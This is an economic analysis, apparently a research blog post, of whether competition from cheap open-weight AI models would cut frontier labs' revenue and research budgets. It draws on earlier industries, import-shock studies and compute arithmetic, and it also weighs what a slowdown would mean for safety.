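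Microsoft's research on browsers grew even though the product earned nothing. A US federal court found in 1999 that the company had spent more than $100 million a year on Internet Explorer, and that its browser team had grown from five or six people in early 1995 to more than 1,000. Microsoft feared that programs running inside a browser would make Windows less important, so it had a reason to invest that didn't depend on browser sales.

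Microsoft released a new version of Internet Explorer almost every year until version 6 came out in August 2001. By then the browser had more than 90% of the market, and Microsoft moved most of the team to other work. The next major version came out in October 2006. Internet Explorer had been free throughout, so its price can't explain why progress stopped. Microsoft stopped because it no longer had a serious competitor.

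Firefox, the competitor that revived browser development, grew out of Netscape's failure. Netscape had published its browser's source code in 1998, and the Mozilla Foundation built Firefox from that code and released it in November 2004. Mozilla earned about $53 million in 2005, almost all of it from search engines that paid for the traffic Firefox sent them. Google, which depended even more on people searching the web, introduced its own browser, Chrome, in 2008. Search advertising has paid for most browser development since.

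Google and Meta could also fund AI with profits from another business, but frontier AI requires far more money. Programmers could improve Netscape's published code a little at a time, and $53 million a year was enough to compete with Microsoft. Developers can adapt a published AI model cheaply too, but they can't turn it into the next frontier model without paying for a new training run. The history of Internet Explorer also suggests that if free models drove OpenAI and Anthropic out of business, the company that had paid for those models might lose interest in making better ones. This risk is missing from the slowdown argument.

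### Manufacturers facing Chinese imports

Evidence from a single industry can be misleading because every industry has peculiarities. China's exports grew enormously after 1990 and affected some products much more than others, so economists can compare many firms that faced competition from cheap imports with firms that didn't.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched US patents to the listed companies that owned them and followed both from 1991 to 2007. Chinese imports might have grown because an American industry was weak rather than because China was getting stronger, so the economists used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict competition in each American industry.

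For each percentage point of the American market that Chinese imports gained, the affected companies' patents fell by about 1.4%, their research spending by about 1% and their worldwide sales by about 0.8%, compared with those of less exposed companies. Imports gained about 2 points on average between 1991 and 1999 and 6.5 points between 1999 and 2007, which implies about 3% fewer patents in the first period and 9% fewer in the second. Patenting by governments and universities didn't fall in the same technologies, so a shortage of new ideas probably didn't cause the decline.

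The companies' number of patents still grew over the whole period. Competition slowed that growth, but nobody could have seen this without a comparison group. Cheap open-weight models could similarly slow AI investment even while it keeps growing.

The American result depends on how Autor and colleagues treated the computer industry. Patents for computers and electronics began to boom well before imports of these goods from China surged, and the boom continued during the surge, so the economists adjusted for the earlier trend. Without the adjustment, imports had almost no measurable effect on patents. The adjustment is reasonable, but AI today looks a lot like computers in the 1990s, when new opportunities were large enough to hide whatever harm competition did.

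In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015) found that competition from Chinese imports increased innovation in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by ten percentage points, the affected firms' patents rose by about 3.2%. The firms also adopted more computers and became more productive. Low-technology firms shrank and closed faster than others, which moved workers toward more advanced firms. The economists estimate that Chinese competition accounted for about 15% of the technological upgrading in these countries between 2000 and 2007.

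To show that imports had caused the change, Bloom and colleagues used the removal of limits on Chinese textile and clothing imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Products with the tightest limits were about to face the largest increase in competition, whatever European firms did. In this smaller group, the effect was much larger, with about 19% more patents for a ten-point rise.

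Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, traced the patent result to a problem with the calculation. Many firms had no patents in some years, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bloom and colleagues added one to every count before taking logs. This distorts comparisons between firms with few patents and firms with many. The table shows the average number of patents per firm in the baseline sample.

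| | 2000 | 2005 | Change | Change after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms most exposed to China | 0.72 | 0.042 | −94% | −39% |
| Other firms | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% | −63% |

Patent counts fell equally fast at firms that were exposed to Chinese import competition and firms that weren't. They fell mainly because many recent applications were still pending when Bloom and colleagues collected the data. Adding one to each count before taking logs makes the exposed firms appear to have done much better. Bloom and colleagues had also run a check that didn't require adding one, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. After they corrected the errors, the effect of competition on patents was either statistically insignificant or negative.

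Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) pointed out in *A reply to Campbell and Mau* that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. Their findings on productivity, computers and the growth of advanced firms don't depend on the patent counts. But patents are the closest of these measures to new research, so the European study is now weak evidence that cheap competition increases such research.

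A later French study, *Opposing Firm Level Responses to the China Shock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022), supports the American result. It distinguishes imports that competed with a firm's products from imports the firm could use as parts or materials. Between 2000 and 2007, each additional percentage point of competition for a firm's products reduced its most valuable patents, those filed in Europe, the United States and Japan, by about 1.3%. Cheaper parts had no clear effect on patents. France was also one of the 12 countries in the European study.

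The distinction between products and parts also applies to AI. An open model competes with what OpenAI sells, but a company like Cursor can use it as a cheap part. The French result suggests that OpenAI might do less research, while Cursor might not do much more.

### What decided the outcome

The table summarizes the five industries.

| Industry | Fall in price | Research spending | Best technology | Who paid afterward |
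|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, from 2007 | Over 80% in a year | Micron: $805 million in 2007, $624 million in 2010, $1.37 billion in 2014 | Improved more slowly, largely because of physics | Three surviving makers |
| Solar panels, 2008–2012 | About 80% | First Solar: $33 million in 2008, $132 million in 2012 | Improved, but some rival designs disappeared | Surviving makers and Chinese governments |
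| Optical networks, from 2000 | Roughly 90% for long-distance capacity | Lucent: $3.52 billion in 2001, $1.49 billion in 2003 | Nearly stalled for five years | Companies that took over Lucent and Nortel |
| Drugs, 1998–2010 | Up to 95% once many generics arrive | Industry: $21 billion in 1998, $51 billion in 2010 | Shifted toward biologics | Buyers of patented drugs |
| Web browsers, from 1995 | 100% | Microsoft: over $100 million a year in the late 1990s | Stalled from 2001, after Microsoft had won | Search advertising |

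Research spending followed revenue more closely than price. Solar panels fell from $4 a watt in 2008 to 80 cents in 2012, a drop of 80%, while annual installations worldwide grew from about 6.6 gigawatts to about 30. The industry's sales therefore hardly changed, going from about $26 billion to about $24 billion. Lucent lost most of its revenue and cut research by nearly the same proportion. On this evidence, AI labs are in a strong position as long as demand keeps growing as it did in 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

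Stronger companies also cut less. In the American import study, companies with more capital per worker than their industry's average hardly reduced their patenting, while the others reduced it by about 2.4% for each point of import competition. The French study found the damage mainly at unproductive firms, and the drug study mainly at companies with weak research. Frontier labs have the best researchers in their industry, which suggests they would be among the last to cut. But strong manufacturers and drug companies could usually pay for research out of profits. OpenAI can't, so its scientific strength may not protect its budget if investors become cautious.

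Concentration helped the memory makers because few new companies could replace the ones that failed. It was less helpful for browsers, where the only remaining company stopped trying to improve its product. A market with several frontier labs and expensive training runs could follow either pattern, depending on whether at least two labs survive.

Government money did little for Western companies that were already failing, but it helped China build a solar industry that did its own research. The money also helped cause the collapse in prices. If China supports open-weight developers for as long as it supported panel makers, that support could pay for research in China and reduce what American labs earn from their own research.

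AI differs most from these industries in how easily competitors can copy a product. Generics arrive only after a drug has been on sale for years, new solar companies couldn't buy First Solar's technology, and each memory maker had to develop its own manufacturing process. In AI, competitors come close to the newest product within months, partly through distillation. Labs that can delay this by limiting access to their best models would be in a position more like First Solar's. Otherwise, they would have to rely on fast-growing demand, because none of these industries kept up expensive research for long on a lead of only a few months.

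## How far less money would slow AI progress

If investors gave labs less money, AI progress would slow only to the extent that it depends on money. A lab with a smaller budget can choose what to cut, and better methods let it get more out of the chips it still has.

### What a lab would cut

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending in 2025 was more evenly divided, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, also according to Epoch AI. OpenAI seems to be moving the same way. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, and says the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026 is about triple its 2025 budget. If those estimates are comparable, research took a little over half of OpenAI's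 computing budget in 2025.

Final training runs are a small part of a lab's research computing, so a lab with less money could maintain their size by running fewer experiments. The size of the final run also doesn't reliably reflect a lab's budget. OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its total research computing was growing.

A cut in capital expenditure might not affect the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Cloud companies could therefore cancel capacity meant for other customers first, though that gets harder as the leading labs' share grows.

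For a given loss of funding, cutting prices to compete with open models reduces a lab's research spending more than losing customers to them, because a lab with fewer customers also spends less on inference. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on research computing and $4 billion on inference, and its total budget then falls to $7 billion. If it has cut prices but still serves every customer, inference still takes $4 billion and research falls by half, to $3 billion. If half of its customers' work has moved to open models instead, inference takes only $2 billion and research gets $5 billion, a cut of 17%.

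### A worked example of the delay

Researchers combine computing power and better algorithms in a single measure called effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the evaluation group METR, describes growth in effective compute as how much more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold.

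If computing power grows by a factor of c each year and better algorithms add a factor of a, the number of years needed to reach 100 times today's effective compute is

log(100) / log(c × a).

The table compares a lab whose computing power grows fourfold each year with one whose computing power only doubles. The rates are illustrative.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Computing power grows fourfold | Computing power doubles | Delay |
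|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.9-fold | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Threefold | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 0.7 years |
| Ninefold | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |

Without algorithmic progress, slower growth in computing power doubles the wait for the same AI progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the delay shrinks to eight to nine months.

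If a lab's computing power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, after 3.3 years the lab would have only a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. A smaller budget would slow progress much less if it kept growing at the old rate. Suppose a lab had 20% less computing power at every date, but its computing power still quadrupled each year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. It would then reach a given capability target only about a month late.

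Anthropic's spending on computing has grown at close to the fourfold rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include inference, so they don't show how fast spending on training grew. Chips also improve each year, so computing power grows faster than spending on it.

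Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, the rate in the table's second row. But frontier labs train at a far larger scale and have methods they don't publish, so their rate may differ.

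### Faster progress without more money

Moonshot, which has raised far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, says that Kimi K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. One reason is that K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialized parts, called experts, at a time. Another is a new way of handling long texts, which Lambert traces to ideas that academics helped develop from late 2024 (Interconnects). A lab with little money can therefore improve its methods quickly, though Lambert also notes that catching up costs less than making the advances first.

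The evidence from Anthropic is more important because it comes from the frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

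*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

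The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so Anthropic may just have started large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) later. A one-time gain like this wouldn't keep reducing the importance of money.

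OpenAI's own data point to an even sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

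But pretraining loss misses a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on GPT-4 by this measure, even though OpenAI released it almost three years later, after making great progress with reasoning. He also notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact.

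gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI solved a long-standing problem with pretraining, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. On that reading, much of the sudden improvement came from money OpenAI had spent earlier, so it says little about what the company could do on a smaller budget.

METR's finding has a similar limit, because Anthropic's progress sped up while its computing power was still growing very fast. The finding is good evidence that labs can speed up without faster growth in spending, but it doesn't show what would happen if spending grew more slowly.

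### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

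(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Halving the computing power for experiments slows progress by 27% if labor stays the same. A lab could make up for that with 76% more research labor, and AI can supply some of it. But AI that does research also needs computing power, which a lab short of money would have to pay for out of the same reduced budget. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their computing power.

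The formula lengthens the delay in the worked example. The lab whose computing power only doubles has half as much as the other lab after one year and a quarter as much after two. If its algorithms would otherwise have improved threefold a year, and its experiments shrink in proportion to its computing power, it reaches the target about 18 months late instead of eight or nine. In the milder case, with 20% less computing power throughout, the delay grows from one month to two.

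In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks Anthropic's acceleration counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labor barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The acceleration doesn't rule out the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

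Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A lab that couldn't afford the large run would miss most of the benefit. Davidson guesses that this effect wouldn't greatly slow AI that was improving itself.

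### If open developers depend on the leaders

When frontier labs slow down, developers who distill their models have less to learn from. How the lag between open and closed models changes depends on how much those developers also slow down. Suppose open models are four months behind, and frontier labs start taking a year to make the progress they now make in six months.

| Open developers | Their progress in the first year, in months at today's pace | Lag after a year |
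|---|---|---|
| Keep their present pace | 12 | None, since they catch up after 8 months |
| Match each frontier model four months later | 8 | 4 months |
| Slow down more than the frontier labs | 4 | 12 months |

In the first row, the slowdown initially reinforces itself because the closed labs lose their lead and then their margins. This feedback ends when open developers reach the frontier, and progress then depends on how much they can spend. In the second row, open developers can't overtake the labs they copy. The closed labs keep their four-month lead, but each month of it now brings half as much improvement to charge for. The lag widens enough for margins to recover and investors to return only in the third row. That could happen if closed labs kept their best models private, or if open developers also ran out of money.

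There is some evidence that open-weight models depend heavily on frontier models. Mowshowitz says Moonshot clearly distilled Claude to build K3. He thinks K3 is closer to the frontier in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most, than in pretraining. He also passes on a suggestion that K3 seemed weaker at cybersecurity than at ordinary coding because Anthropic's Fable refuses many security tasks, which would have left Moonshot fewer answers to copy. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, though Denain and Wu point out that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

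The case against copying as the main explanation is at least as good. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3, and that Moonshot solved many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that distillation is nowhere near the whole explanation. Denain and Wu estimate that 23% of MiniMax's spending went to final runs, a large share which suggested that it had saved on experiments by copying. Without its Hailuo video models, the estimate drops to about 12%, close to the figures for Z.ai and OpenAI, though they consider 12% a lower bound.

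Open developers have also kept up as Anthropic's progress sped up. Their lag grew only slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Learning from the frontier could explain that, but so could AI coding tools that every developer can use. Followers also learn from more than model outputs. Anthropic said it made redactions in METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that knowing a rival's methods would help them.

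If frontier labs stopped making progress, Moonshot could probably keep improving its models, though more slowly than it does now. Its lag behind those labs would then shrink, and they wouldn't regain their lost margins without some other change.

### Whether a slower frontier would be safer

Lambert welcomes a slowdown because it gives more time and spreads power. He also values the closed labs' lead, because he thinks it is much safer if people first use the best models under a company's control, several months before similar open weights appear. He considers that lag short whether it is three months or nine, and he wants a crash program to build up independent testing of AI models.

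Cheap open models can delay a capability at the frontier without delaying its arrival in open weights. Suppose closed labs would otherwise reach a dangerous capability in month 24 and open models in month 30. If competition delays the closed labs by three months but also shortens the lag to three months, closed labs reach the capability in month 27 and open models still reach it in month 30. Defenders then have three months of warning instead of six.

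Critics worry about misuse once the weights are public. Mowshowitz saw no sign that Moonshot had built safeguards into K3, and says anyone could remove them from an open-weight model anyway. On GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology, K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Fable refused most of the questions. Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, which makes regulation harder.

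Lambert thinks people have exaggerated the present danger of open-weight models. In July 2026 he wrote that releasing Anthropic's Claude Mythos with open weights would have done relatively minor harm, even though its hacking abilities had alarmed many people. He expects that releasing much stronger models would do more harm.

Even if less money slowed AI progress, labs could still rush to release models before their rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a deliberate slowdown, in which labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants to work on shared measures, but warns that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn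 from reinforcement learning.

A slowdown caused by lost profits has no such milestones, and a lab under pressure might cut safety research first. Safety work took only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the July week that EconoTimes describes. In the worked example with threefold algorithmic progress, the slower lab reaches its target in 2.6 years instead of 1.9. If it halved its safety budget, it would finish only 1.3 years' worth of safety research at the old rate by then. It would have to keep at least 72% of the budget to finish the 1.9 years' worth it would have done without the slowdown. Governments and researchers outside the lab would still gain the extra eight or nine months.
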